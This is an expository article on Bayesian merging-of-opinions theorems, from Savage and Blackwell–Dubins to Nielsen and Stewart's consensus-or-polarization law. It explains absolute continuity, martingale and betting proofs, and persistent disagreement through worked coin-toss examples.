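# When Bayesians who share evidence come to agree: merging-of-opinions theorems and their limits

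## Bayesian updating by two people who see the same evidence

Merging-of-opinions theorems give conditions under which the opinions of people who start out disagreeing grow closer as they see the same evidence. In the Bayesian setting, a person's opinions are probabilities, and the rules of probability determine how new evidence changes them. Those rules put few limits on the starting probabilities, and in the 1950s many statisticians thought that a method that left this choice so open could not serve science. Savage (1972) gave an early answer in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known merging theorem in 1962.

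Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, describe Savage's strategy as locating objectivity in agreement. On this view, the free choice of a starting point does limited harm if shared evidence can be expected to bring different people to the same conclusion. Economists also use such results to defend a common modelling assumption. According to Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, most economic models assume a common prior, meaning that people start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. The usual defence is that long shared experience would have brought people to agree anyway.

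### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose there are two kinds of coin that look the same. A heads-heavy coin lands heads 75% of the time, and a tails-heavy coin 25% of the time. Ann and Ben are about to watch someone toss one of these coins. The kind of coin is the state, the unobserved fact that the evidence is about (written θ in the literature), and each toss is a signal. Ann gives probability 0.9 to the coin being heads-heavy, and Ben gives it 0.1. These are their priors, their probabilities before they take account of the evidence. Their probabilities afterwards are their posteriors.

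Bayes' rule connects the two. The posterior probability of a state is its prior probability, times the probability of the evidence if that state is the true one, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The last quantity is a nuisance, and it cancels when one compares two states. So it is easier to work with odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

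The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For heads it is 0.75/0.25 = 3 in favor of the heads-heavy coin, and for tails it is 1/3. Ann starts at odds of 9 to 1, so one head takes her to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. Ben starts at 1 to 9, and the same head takes him to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. Given the kind of coin, the tosses are independent, so their ratios multiply, and the combined ratio depends only on how many more heads than tails there are.

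Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 3, Ann starts at +2 and Ben at −2. Every head adds 1 to both values and every tail subtracts 1 from both, so the distance between them is still 4 after a million tosses.

| Heads minus tails | Ann's probability | Ben's probability | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds (base 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 4 |
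| 2 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.9986 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.9998 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.999998 | 0.99985 | 0.00015 | 4 |

Ann's and Ben's probabilities for the heads-heavy coin converge because both approach 1, not because the evidence corrects either prior. A long surplus of tails would bring them together near 0 in the same way. After ten surplus heads, Ben still thinks the tails-heavy coin about 81 times as probable as Ann does. That difference matters little to someone betting on the next toss, but a good deal to someone insuring against the unlikely case.

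The probabilities also don't have to approach each other steadily. Suppose two people start at 0.1 and 0.001. After four surplus heads, the first is at 0.9 and the second at about 0.075. The gap has grown from about a tenth to more than eight tenths, although both have interpreted every toss identically and moved in the same direction. Further heads will close the gap, but an observer who saw only this stage could easily be misled.

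### Savage's theorem

Savage showed how confident Ben should be, before the first toss, that the evidence will lead him to the truth. The result applies to any finite list of states and any signals that are independent, given the state, with a distribution the person knows. If the true state has a positive prior probability, and no two states with positive prior probability give the signals the same distribution, then the probability that the person becomes nearly certain of the true state approaches 1 as the number of observations grows.

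If the coin is heads-heavy, each toss raises the log-odds by 1 with probability 0.75 and lowers them by 1 with probability 0.25, so the expected change is +1/2. By the law of large numbers, the average change over many tosses is very probably close to 1/2. After n tosses the log-odds are therefore near their starting value plus n/2, and any fixed starting value eventually becomes negligible compared with n/2.

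For the general case, Savage has to show that the average step towards the truth is positive. He uses the inverted likelihood ratio, whose expected value under the true state is at most 1 (for the coin, 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1). The average logarithm of a quantity that varies is less than the logarithm of its average, so the expected logarithm of the inverted ratio is below zero, and that of the ratio itself is above zero. The average step is zero only if each signal is equally likely under both states, which makes the signals irrelevant.

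At least with coins this different, a realistic amount of evidence is enough for the theorem to matter in practice. If the coin is heads-heavy, the chance that Ben's probability for that hypothesis is still below 0.99 after 50 tosses is about 0.3%. But a prior of exactly zero stays at zero however many heads come up, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

Ann and Ben use the same likelihoods and neither rules out either coin, so each expects both of them to learn the truth and therefore to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues define asymptotic learning as a person being sure in advance that they will end up certain of the true state, and asymptotic agreement as both people being sure in advance that their probabilities for the state will end up equal. Savage's theorem implies both when the two people know the signal frequencies for each state and those frequencies differ between states.

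Savage claimed less for the result than some later writers have. He wrote that evidence brings people to similar opinions, not identical ones, which fits the constant gap between their log-odds. He also pointed out that for any programme of observation fixed in advance, however long, there are pairs of opinions that nobody can expect it to reconcile, even though neither is extreme in any precise sense. For example, fifty tosses can multiply the odds by at most 3 to the power 50, or roughly 7 followed by 23 zeros, so someone who starts at one in 10 to the power 30 will still firmly disbelieve after fifty heads in a row. Enough evidence will bring any two open-minded people close together, but the amount needed depends on the pair and has no upper limit.

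### What "almost surely" means

Savage's proof concerns long but finite runs and probabilities that approach 1. In stronger versions, the run is infinite and learning happens "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. These versions need a slightly stronger assumption, that the chances of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up, as Cisewski and colleagues note. The probability always comes from some person's prior. If a theorem shows that Ann will almost surely learn the truth, it means that her own prior gives probability 1 to her learning it. She may still fail to learn it in cases to which her prior gives probability zero.

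Such exceptions can happen. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, recall the philosopher Clark Glymour's 1980 complaint that the theorems show only that rational Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will. Suppose the coin on the table is fair, a possibility that neither Ann nor Ben considered. The surplus of heads then drifts up and down without settling, and under the fair coin's probabilities it is certain to return to zero again and again. Every time it does, Ann is back at 0.9 and Ben at 0.1. Savage's theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover this case, because both of them gave probability zero to a coin that lands heads half the time in the long run.

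### One toss that drives two people apart

So far Ann and Ben have agreed about what each toss means. Nielsen and Stewart show what can happen when they disagree about this, using an example with one fair coin. Suppose Ann's probability that a certain painting is a forgery is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1. Both accept that the coin is fair and that it has nothing to do with the painting. The coin and the painting "match" if either the painting is a forgery and the coin lands heads, or the painting is genuine and the coin lands tails. Ann's probability for a match is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 1/2, and Ben's is also 1/2.

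The coin lands heads, so a match now means that the painting is a forgery. Ann's probability of forgery moves to 0.9 and Ben's to 0.1. Tails would have moved each of them just as far in the opposite direction, and they could have worked this out before the toss. Neither has made a mistake. More tosses will not help, because only evidence about the painting bears on their remaining disagreement.

Ann's likelihood ratio for heads is 9, meaning that she considers heads 9 times as probable if there is a match as if there is not. Ben's is 1/9. Nielsen and Stewart prove more generally that when two people both have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for a claim, evidence raises the higher probability and lowers the lower one exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person with the higher probability and below 1 for the other. People with the same likelihoods for a claim can therefore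 never move in opposite directions on it.

Less contrived cases have the same structure as the matching coin. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts assess an election in which two parties each have two candidates. Both experts learn who won the primaries, and each updates sensibly from their earlier view of the candidates. One thinks the first party picked its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one, and so lowers the first party's chances from 5/12 to 1/3. The other already thought the first party's nominee was the strongest of the four, and raises the party's chances from 7/12 to 2/3.

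In 1979, Lord and colleagues gave people on both sides of the death penalty debate the same conflicting studies of deterrence, and each side became more convinced of its original view. Lee Ross and Craig Anderson later wrote that such behavior went against any normative strategy imaginable. That is false as a general claim, because the polling experts respond the same way when they follow Bayes' rule. But the examples don't establish whether the 1979 subjects had background beliefs that would justify their response.

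### Measuring disagreement as a whole

Ann and Ben's agreement about the match was shallow. They already disagreed about the painting, and the toss moved that disagreement onto a claim where it had not shown. To see this one needs a measure that does not depend on which claim one happens to ask about. The usual choice is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two people give to any one event:

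d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

(Strictly, it is the least upper bound, since there may be no single event that attains it.) It is 0 when two people agree about everything and 1 when they disagree as much as possible, as when one is certain of something that the other gives probability zero. The distance between Ann and Ben, taken over all combinations of painting and coin, was 0.8 before the toss and is still 0.8 afterwards.

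Overall disagreement can shrink while disagreement on a particular question grows. Nielsen and Stewart construct a version of the election in which the gap between the experts' probabilities for which party will win grows from 1/12 to 1/3, while the total variation distance falls from 5/8 to 1/3.

In the theorems that follow, the events usually concern the entire future of the evidence, which makes total variation a strict standard. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people who are unsure of a coin's bias over the whole range from 0 to 1. At first, one gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.11 and the other gives it 0.89. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future, which began at 0.99, is still 0.23. The whole future includes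 events such as the long-run share of heads ending up above a cutoff near 0.64, and the two people still give such events noticeably different probabilities.

### Learning the truth, predicting alike, agreeing on the hypothesis

Saying that Bayesians "converge" can mean any of three things: a person learns the true state, two people come to make the same predictions, or two people come to give the state the same probability. In Savage's setting all three happen together, which makes them easy to confuse. With small changes to the coin example, some happen without the others.

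Suppose Ben gives the heads-heavy coin a prior of zero. Ann is still sure that she will learn which coin it is, but she is 90% confident that it is the heads-heavy one, and if it is, Ben will never believe it. Being sure that she will learn the truth therefore gives her no reason to expect agreement. Ben, however, is sure that Ann will come to agree with him.

Suppose Ann and Ben want to know which of two mints made the coin. One mint makes only heads-heavy coins and the other only tails-heavy ones. If Ann and Ben both believe the reverse, they will predict the tosses well but agree, with near certainty, on the wrong mint. If only Ben believes the reverse, they will make the same predictions about every future toss, but Ann will become convinced of the right mint and Ben of the wrong one. The tosses can't reveal the error because they carry no information about which mint makes which kind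 of coin.

Two people can also agree on which hypothesis is true but disagree about what will happen next. Suppose Ann is certain that the two kinds of coin land heads 75% and 25% of the time, while Ben is certain that the figures are 90% and 10%. A large surplus of heads will convince both that the coin is the kind that favors heads, but Ann will keep giving the next toss a 0.75 probability of heads and Ben will keep giving it 0.9, however many more tosses they see.

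Which outcome matters depends on how the opinions will be used. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that economists judging a policy want to know what it will do and care little about how often future studies will report a given estimate. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about agreement in predictions. It requires only that the two priors agree on which events are possible, a condition called absolute continuity, and it needs no hypotheses or known likelihoods.

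## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem and its proof

Blackwell and Dubins asked what happens to the forecasts of two people who watch the same endless sequence of observations. Let P be Ann's prior and Q be Ben's. Each now gives probabilities to whole infinite sequences, so it covers any question one could ask about the data, such as whether a run of a hundred tails will ever occur, or what share of heads the tosses will settle at. After n observations Ann and Ben have seen the same history, and each uses Bayes' rule to work out new probabilities for everything that could follow. Let d_n be the total variation distance between these two forecasts of the whole future. The theorem is:

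If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d_n goes to zero as n grows, with probability 1 according to Q.

Absolute continuity means that every event with probability zero under Ann's distribution P also has probability zero under Ben's distribution Q. The theorem doesn't require the observations to be independent or either person's beliefs to be correct.

Absolute continuity concerns only probabilities of exactly zero. Ann may give an event a probability of 0.01 and Ben 0.99 without violating it. But if Ann gives an event probability zero and Ben gives it one in a million, the condition fails, although their opinions are much closer than in the first case. Nielsen and Stewart use numbers like these to argue that its failure is a poor definition of radical disagreement.

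The condition also covers events that take infinitely many tosses to settle. Suppose Ann and Ben are both certain that the tosses are independent, but Ann is certain that the chance of heads is 0.5 and Ben that it is 0.6. Both consider every finite run of heads and tails possible. But Ben is certain that the share of heads will tend to 0.6, and Ann gives that probability zero, so the condition fails, and their forecasts of the next toss stay 0.1 apart forever. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition in terms of statistics. Whenever Ann is sure that a statistic of the data will settle at a particular value, Ben must be sure of it too, whatever the statistic.

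### One direction or both

The conclusion holds with probability 1 under Q, so Ben should expect it to hold. In the earlier example where Ben alone had ruled out the heads-heavy coin, Q was absolutely continuous with respect to P, but P was not absolutely continuous with respect to Q. That is why Ben was certain of agreement, while Ann gave it a probability of only 0.1.

If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the two priors agree on which events have positive probability. The theorem then also applies with their roles exchanged, so both people are certain that their forecasts will merge.

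The theorem also applies when there is only one forecaster. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) explain in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that Q can stand for the process that generates the data instead of for Ben's opinion. Ann's forecasts then become accurate in the long run, as long as she has not ruled out anything the process gives positive probability. She can meet this condition by having a grain of truth in her prior, meaning that the prior is a weighted average of the true process and something else, with positive weight on the true process. In game theory, Kalai and Lehrer used this version in 1993 to argue that players of a repeated game who keep updating will eventually predict one another's play and so reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

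### Countable additivity and conditional forecasts

Like the "almost surely" versions of Savage's theorem, this one requires countable additivity, which means that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational preference don't require this property, and Pomatto and colleagues construct a case where merging fails without it. In a simplified version, Ben is certain that a sequence of 0s and 1s will contain infinitely many 1s. Ann gives half her probability to Ben's view and half to the process switching at some date to producing only 0s, but she gives probability zero to the switch happening on any particular date.

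Whatever Ann has seen, she is sure that any switch is still to come, so the data never change her probability of a switch. She continues to give infinitely many 1s a probability of 1/2, while Ben gives it 1, even though Ben's prior makes up half of hers. Countable additivity rules this out, because if a switch had probability zero on each date, the probability of it ever happening would also be zero. Ann would have to divide her probability of a switch among the dates, and as dates passed without one, less and less would remain for later dates.

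Blackwell and Dubins also assume that Ann's prior is "predictive", meaning that it supplies a proper probability distribution over the future for each possible history. Such a family of distributions is usually called a regular conditional probability. For coin tosses, the probability of a future event given a history is the probability of the history followed by the event, divided by the probability of the history. For measurements on a continuous scale, every exact history may have probability zero, and the division becomes 0/0. Suitable distributions still exist for sequences of real numbers and most other data a statistician would meet, but not for some unusual mathematical spaces. This assumption matters much less in practice than absolute continuity.

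### The martingale proof

The standard proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that Ben and Ann gave in advance to the history that has actually occurred:

Z_n = Q(history up to n) / P(history up to n)

This is a likelihood ratio with the two priors in place of the hypotheses, and it starts at 1. Absolute continuity guarantees that a corresponding quantity Z exists for the whole infinite sequence, namely the density of Q relative to P. Ben's probability for an event is the average of Z over all sequences, weighted by Ann's probabilities, with Z counted as zero wherever the event does not occur.

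In the original coin example, Ann gives the heads-heavy coin a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. If the coin is heads-heavy, Z is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and if it is tails-heavy, Z is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Z_n depends on the surplus of heads so far:

| Heads minus tails | Z_n | Z/Z_n if the coin is heads-heavy | Z/Z_n if it is tails-heavy | d_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.111 | 9.0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.506 | 41.0 | 0.488 |
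| 4 | 0.123 | 0.901 | 73.0 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.112 | 0.988 | 80.0 | 0.012 |

As the surplus grows, Z_n approaches 1/9, the value of Z for a heads-heavy coin. QuantEcon sets out the general argument in four steps.

1. **Z_n converges to Z.** Suppose the next observation is x. Ann gives this the probability P(history, x)/P(history), and it would change the ratio to Q(history, x)/P(history, x). If one multiplies these and adds up over all possible x, the result is Q(history)/P(history), which is Z_n again. So Ann always expects the next value of the ratio to equal the present one. Probabilists call such a quantity a martingale, and Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never falls below zero almost surely converges. The limit is Z, because Z_n is also Ann's best estimate of Z from the first n observations, and the observations eventually determine the whole sequence. Ann is certain of this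 convergence, so by absolute continuity Ben is too.

2. **The limit is positive, according to Ben.** His probability for the event that Z equals zero is the average of Z over that event, which is zero. This matters because the next step divides by Z_n.

3. **The ratio Z/Z_n tends to 1.** After n observations, Ben's forecast of the future has density Z/Z_n relative to Ann's. A density of 1 everywhere would mean that the forecasts were identical. Steps 1 and 2 show that the density tends to 1 on the sequence that actually unfolds.

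4. **The distance tends to zero.** The distance averages over every future that Ann still considers possible, using the formula

   d_n = (Ann's expected value of |Z − Z_n|, given the history) / 2Z_n

   The denominator approaches 2Z, which is positive, so the proof has to show that the numerator goes to zero.

Step 4 needs care because Z/Z_n may remain far from 1 on futures that don't occur. In the table, the ratio for a tails-heavy coin climbs towards 81, but the distance still goes to zero because Ann's probability for that coin does. For the general case, the proof splits Z into a part capped at some large number M and the excess over M. Ann's error in estimating the capped part is at most M, and her expected error goes to zero. The excess contributes, in the limit, at most twice the amount by which Z exceeds M on the actual sequence. Since Z is finite there, a large enough M makes that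 amount zero.

The distance doesn't have to fall at every step. An example from QuantEcon has five possible outcomes. Ann gives each a probability of 0.2, while Ben gives them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance between them is 0.2. An observation then reveals whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. If it is among the first two, the distance rises to 0.5, and otherwise it falls to about 0.17. Before the observation, both expect the distance to grow, Ben to 0.23 on average and Ann to 0.30. A second observation reveals the outcome and ends the disagreement.

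### The betting proof

Miller and Sanchirico consider the martingale proof elegant but unintuitive. Their alternative requires nothing more advanced than a law of large numbers and starts from the fact that two people who assign different probabilities to an event can always find a bet that both expect to win.

Suppose Ann is certain that the chance of heads is 0.5 and Ben is certain that it is 0.6. Ann pays Ben 9 dollars for heads, and Ben pays Ann 11 dollars for tails. Ann expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 dollar per toss, and Ben expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 dollar. If they repeat the bet forever, each is certain of winning an average of one dollar per toss. Since one's gain is the other's loss, Ann gives probability 0 to Ben's winning a dollar per toss in the long run, while Ben gives it probability 1.

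The general proof constructs such bets for any two priors. Suppose the theorem were false, so that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P but Ben gives positive probability to d_n not going to zero. Then, for some fixed ε, Ben gives positive probability to his and Ann's forecasts differing by more than ε infinitely often. We can choose the events they disagree about so that each is settled after finitely many observations, because such events approximate any event about the infinite future arbitrarily closely.

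Each time they disagree by more than ε about such an event, they bet on it. If Ann gives the event probability p and Ben gives it q, the payments from Ben to Ann are

(2 − p − q) / (p − q) if the event occurs, and −(p + q) / (p − q) if it does not,

where a negative number means that Ann pays Ben. A little algebra shows that Ann expects to win exactly 1 and that Ben also expects to win exactly 1. Because p and q differ by more than ε, no payment is larger than 2/ε.

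Ann and Ben wait for each bet to settle before they make the next one. The expected result of a new bet is then the same whatever happened in the earlier ones, so the bets are uncorrelated. Since the stakes are also bounded, a law of large numbers applies. Ann is certain that her average winnings will tend to +1 if the disagreements never stop, and Ben is certain that they will tend to −1 in that case. Ben therefore gives positive probability to the event that the disagreements never stop and Ann loses 1 per bet on average, but Ann gives it probability zero, which contradicts absolute continuity.

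Miller and Sanchirico think this proof makes the theorem less impressive. The proof turns any lasting disagreement about forecasts into a disagreement about what is possible, so in their view someone who assumes absolute continuity has more or less assumed convergence. They picture the possible histories as a tree, with each person's probabilities for the next observation written at every fork. If two people filled in the forks separately, nothing would make their numbers become more similar further along the tree. Bayes' rule only converts between probabilities at the forks and probabilities for whole sequences.

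Pomatto and colleagues prove a result that supports this view. If Ann gives every finite history a positive probability and her forecasts merge with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P, so no weaker condition guarantees merging in that case. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is still useful when one can check the condition without already knowing whether the forecasts merge. Miller and Sanchirico accept that the condition is reasonable when both people take the observations to be independent draws from one distribution with a few unknown parameters. A coin of unknown bias is the simplest example.

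*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) develops the betting idea into a theorem that doesn't need absolute continuity. Two forecasters repeatedly announce probabilities for the infinite future. A third player, Sceptic, starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster and bets at the prices their probabilities imply, without ever going into debt. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the total variation distance between the forecasts goes to zero, or Sceptic's money against at least one forecaster grows without limit, which Vovk takes as discrediting that forecaster.

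Sceptic bets against each forecaster on the outcomes to which the other assigns a higher probability. Suppose the forecasts for heads are again 0.5 and 0.6. With the right stakes, heads multiplies Sceptic's money against the first forecaster by 1.101 and against the second by 0.918, while tails multiplies the two sums by 0.899 and 1.124. Either way, the product of the two sums grows by about 1%. After 1,000 such tosses the product has grown about 26,000-fold, so at least one of the sums must have grown at least 160-fold.

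This guarantee holds for every possible sequence, with no exceptions of probability zero, and the forecasts don't have to come from a prior. But the conclusion is weaker, because the forecasts can stay apart forever as long as at least one forecaster predicts the data badly.

### Two priors on a coin's bias

Suppose now that Ann and Ben agree that the tosses are independent with a fixed chance of heads, but neither knows what that chance is. A convenient way to describe their uncertainty is with Beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), where p is the chance of heads, and it leads to a simple forecast for the next toss:

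probability of heads = (a + heads so far) / (a + b + tosses so far)

The numbers a and b thus act like counts of heads and tails that the person has already seen. Ann's prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats all biases as equally likely. Ben's is Beta(10, 10), which favors nearly fair coins. Both densities are positive for every bias strictly between 0 and 1, so the two priors give positive probability to the same events, and Ann and Ben are both certain that their forecasts will merge.

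| Tosses | Heads | Ann's forecast for the next toss | Ben's forecast for the next toss | d_n | Z_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

After 100 tosses, Ann's forecast is 71/102 and Ben's is 80/120. Ben's twenty imaginary tosses still pull his forecast noticeably towards one half, but after 1,000 real tosses they make little difference.

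Ann and Ben make the same forecast for the first toss but disagree about longer runs. Ann gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1 in 11, and Ben about 1 in 217. Such disagreements are why d_n, the distance between their forecasts for the whole future, starts at 0.54. As the data come in, their forecasts for the next toss move apart and then together again, while d_n falls at each stage shown. QuantEcon shows that, for priors of this kind, d_n equals the distance between their posteriors for the coin's bias.

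As the forecasts merge, Z_n converges not to 1 but to the ratio of Ben's prior density to Ann's at the long-run share of heads. If that share is 0.7, the limit is about 0.73. Ben will always have considered such a sequence somewhat less likely than Ann did, but once Z_n has almost stopped changing, their forecasts of the data still to come almost agree.

### Speed, unobserved states and excluded sequences

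The distances in the last table come from the formulas for Beta priors. The theorem itself gives no rate, and it also covers pairs of priors that merge far more slowly. Vovk's version gives no rate either. He writes that, as far as he knows, all results of this kind about long-term forecasts describe only what happens in the limit, and he calls finite-sample versions an important direction for research.

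The theorem also applies only to events that the observations will eventually settle. Ann and Ben's forecasts can merge while their opinions about an unobserved state don't, as in the example of the two mints.

Finally, the exceptions that have probability zero under Q can include cases people care about. Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is exactly 0.7. Ann and Ben both spread their probability smoothly over all biases, so each gives probability zero to the share of heads tending to 0.7, or to any other single number. The theorem implies only that the biases for which merging fails, if any, have a total probability of zero, so it does not guarantee that their opinions will merge for this coin.

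For a coin, QuantEcon closes this gap with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under this theorem, both posteriors come to resemble the same narrow bell curve around the observed share of heads, so Ann's and Ben's forecasts do merge when the bias is exactly 0.7. The exceptions can be more serious in models with infinitely many unknown parameters. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that a Bayesian's posterior in such a model can fail to settle on the true value, even when the prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of it.

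## What happens when priors disagree about what is possible

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires Ben's prior to be absolutely continuous with respect to Ann's, meaning that he gives probability zero to every event to which she gives probability zero. This is easy to satisfy when there are finitely many outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben will watch only ten coin tosses, which have 1,024 possible sequences. If Ann gives each sequence some positive probability, however small, any prior Ben might have meets the condition. It fails only if Ann gives probability zero to a sequence to which Ben gives positive probability.

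Miller and Sanchirico suspect that absolute continuity became a popular assumption because it is so plausible in finite cases like this one. But an endless series of tosses has uncountably many possible sequences, more than any list could contain, and no prior can give all of them positive probability. At most 10 sequences can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most 100 can each have 0.01 or more, and so on. The sequences with positive probability therefore fit in a list, and all the others have probability zero.

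These zeros don't always cause disagreement. The two Beta priors in the previous section gave every infinite sequence probability zero, and Ann and Ben were still certain that their forecasts would merge. Disagreement arises when one person gives probability zero to a large set of sequences and the other doesn't, as in the earlier case of two people who are certain of chances of 0.5 and 0.6. Although the first person gives every sequence of ten tosses the same probability, each person gives probability zero to a set of infinite sequences that the other gives probability one.

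The table shows how this conflict builds up. It gives the total variation distance between these two people's priors, restricted to events that the first n tosses settle.

| Tosses considered | Distance between the priors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| all | 1 |

The distance is below 1 for any finite number of tosses. Miller and Sanchirico state the example for chances of 1/2 and 1/2 + ε, and the result is the same for any ε above zero. With a smaller ε, it takes more tosses for the distance to get close to 1.

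No prior can satisfy the condition with respect to every other possible prior. For every number between 0 and 1, it would have to give positive probability to the share of heads tending to that number, because someone could be certain that it does. These events are mutually exclusive and there are uncountably many of them, so their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Nielsen and Stewart make the same point about large probability spaces in general, and take it as one reason to doubt that rationality requires absolute continuity.

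### The consensus-or-polarization law

Nielsen and Stewart also work out what Ann should expect when absolute continuity fails. They start from a standard result, the Lebesgue decomposition theorem, by which any prior P can be written as a weighted average

P = δ × Pᵃ + (1 − δ) × Pˢ

where Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ is singular to Q. Two distributions are singular if there is an event to which one gives probability 1 and the other probability zero. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far P satisfies the condition. Nielsen and Stewart's law is that Ann, whose prior is P, gives probability δ to her forecasts merging with Ben's and probability 1 − δ to the distance between them tending to 1. She therefore gives probability zero to the distance settling at 0.6, say, or going up and down forever.

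Suppose Ann gives probability 0.8 to the tosses being independent with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and considers all values of that chance equally likely. She gives the remaining 0.2 to a hidden mechanism that makes the results alternate, starting with heads. Ben is certain there is no mechanism and otherwise agrees with Ann. Here δ is 0.8. Ben gives probability zero to the results alternating forever, so the distance between their forecasts of the whole future always equals Ann's current probability for the mechanism.

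| Alternating tosses so far | Distance | Ann's probability of heads next | Ben's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The first toss that breaks the pattern would reduce the distance to zero. If none does, Ann becomes ever more certain of the mechanism, while Ben keeps treating each result as a coincidence. Their initial disagreement was modest, and Ben was open-minded about every bias the coin might have, but he had not considered that the tosses might be dependent.

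Nielsen and Stewart compare Ann's prior P to a coin toss that selects Pᵃ with probability δ and Pˢ otherwise. If the data come from Pᵃ, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that forecasts based on Pᵃ merge with Ben's. It also implies that they merge with Ann's, because any event with probability zero under P has probability zero under Pᵃ. Ann's and Ben's forecasts therefore merge with each other. If the data come from Pˢ, some event has probability 1 under Pˢ and probability 0 for Ben. Updating cannot change either value, so Ben's distance from forecasts based on Pˢ is always 1. Ann's forecasts merge with those based on Pˢ, so her distance from Ben tends to 1.

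The law assumes that Ann and Ben share evidence, in the sense that any finite history with positive probability for Ann also has positive probability for Ben. Otherwise Ben could observe something he had given probability zero, and he could not use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs. The law also assumes that the infinite sequence of observations settles every event in question. So absolute continuity can fail only for events that take infinitely many observations to settle.

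The converse of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also follows from the law. If Ann and Ben share evidence and Ann is certain that they will merge, δ must be 1. Kalai and Lehrer first proved this in 1994 for evidence that comes as a choice from a list of alternatives, and Nielsen and Stewart remove that restriction. For a direct argument, suppose Ann gives probability 0.3 to an event that has probability zero for Ben. Ben's probability stays at zero, while Ann now expects her later probabilities to average 0.3. If she were certain that their forecasts would merge, that average would have to go to zero, so her later probabilities could not average 0.3. Pomatto and colleagues prove their version using a sequence of events whose probabilities shrink to zero for one person but stay above a fixed level for the other.

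Under Nielsen and Stewart's law, the classic merging result seems to weaken only gradually as its strong assumption is relaxed. If δ is 0.99, Ann is still 99% confident of merging. The remaining 1 − δ is her probability that the truth lies somewhere Ben has ruled out, and in many cases she could estimate it. Nielsen and Stewart nevertheless conclude that the classic result is something of an artifact of its assumption, since even a mild relaxation changes the conclusion. The word "polarization" may also suggest more conflict than there is, because the distance concerns the whole infinite future and can be 1 even while forecasts of the next toss move closer together.

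### Priors as trees of separate forecasts

Miller and Sanchirico picture a prior as a tree with a forecast at every fork, which helps in judging how often to expect two priors to satisfy the condition. For someone who considers all biases of a coin equally likely, the probability of heads is 1/2 at the first fork, 2/3 after one head, 3/4 after two heads, and 1/2 after a head and a tail. For someone certain that the coin is fair, it is 1/2 at every fork. After each toss, both people follow the matching branch and read off the next forecast, which was already there before the first toss.

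The first person learns from experience only because the probabilities in that tree already follow the observed frequencies. Someone who assigned arbitrary probabilities at every fork would also obey Bayes' rule.

In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, Miller and Sanchirico (1997) ask how likely two people with priors drawn at random from a population are ever to come to agree about the next observation. This kind of agreement, called weak merging, is less demanding than merging over the whole future. They prove that, for a broad class of populations, the two priors almost surely have no chance of weakly merging. The priors are also almost surely singular, meaning that each person is certain of something the other considers impossible.

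The simplest population comes from a case that David Freedman worked out in 1966, in which each person has an independent random number between 0 and 1 at every fork. The average gap between two people's numbers is 1/3 at every fork, however late. In another of Miller and Sanchirico's examples, each number is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal chances. Whatever the data, two people from this population have different numbers at about half the forks they pass.

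Their theorem covers any population that meets one of two conditions along each path through the tree.

- The numbers that people have at distant forks do not bunch around a single value. More exactly, consider the largest share of people whose numbers fall in any one interval of width 2ε. The lower limit of this share as one moves along the path has to go to zero as ε does.
- Numbers at forks far apart on the path are nearly independent of each other, and the variation between people does not die out.

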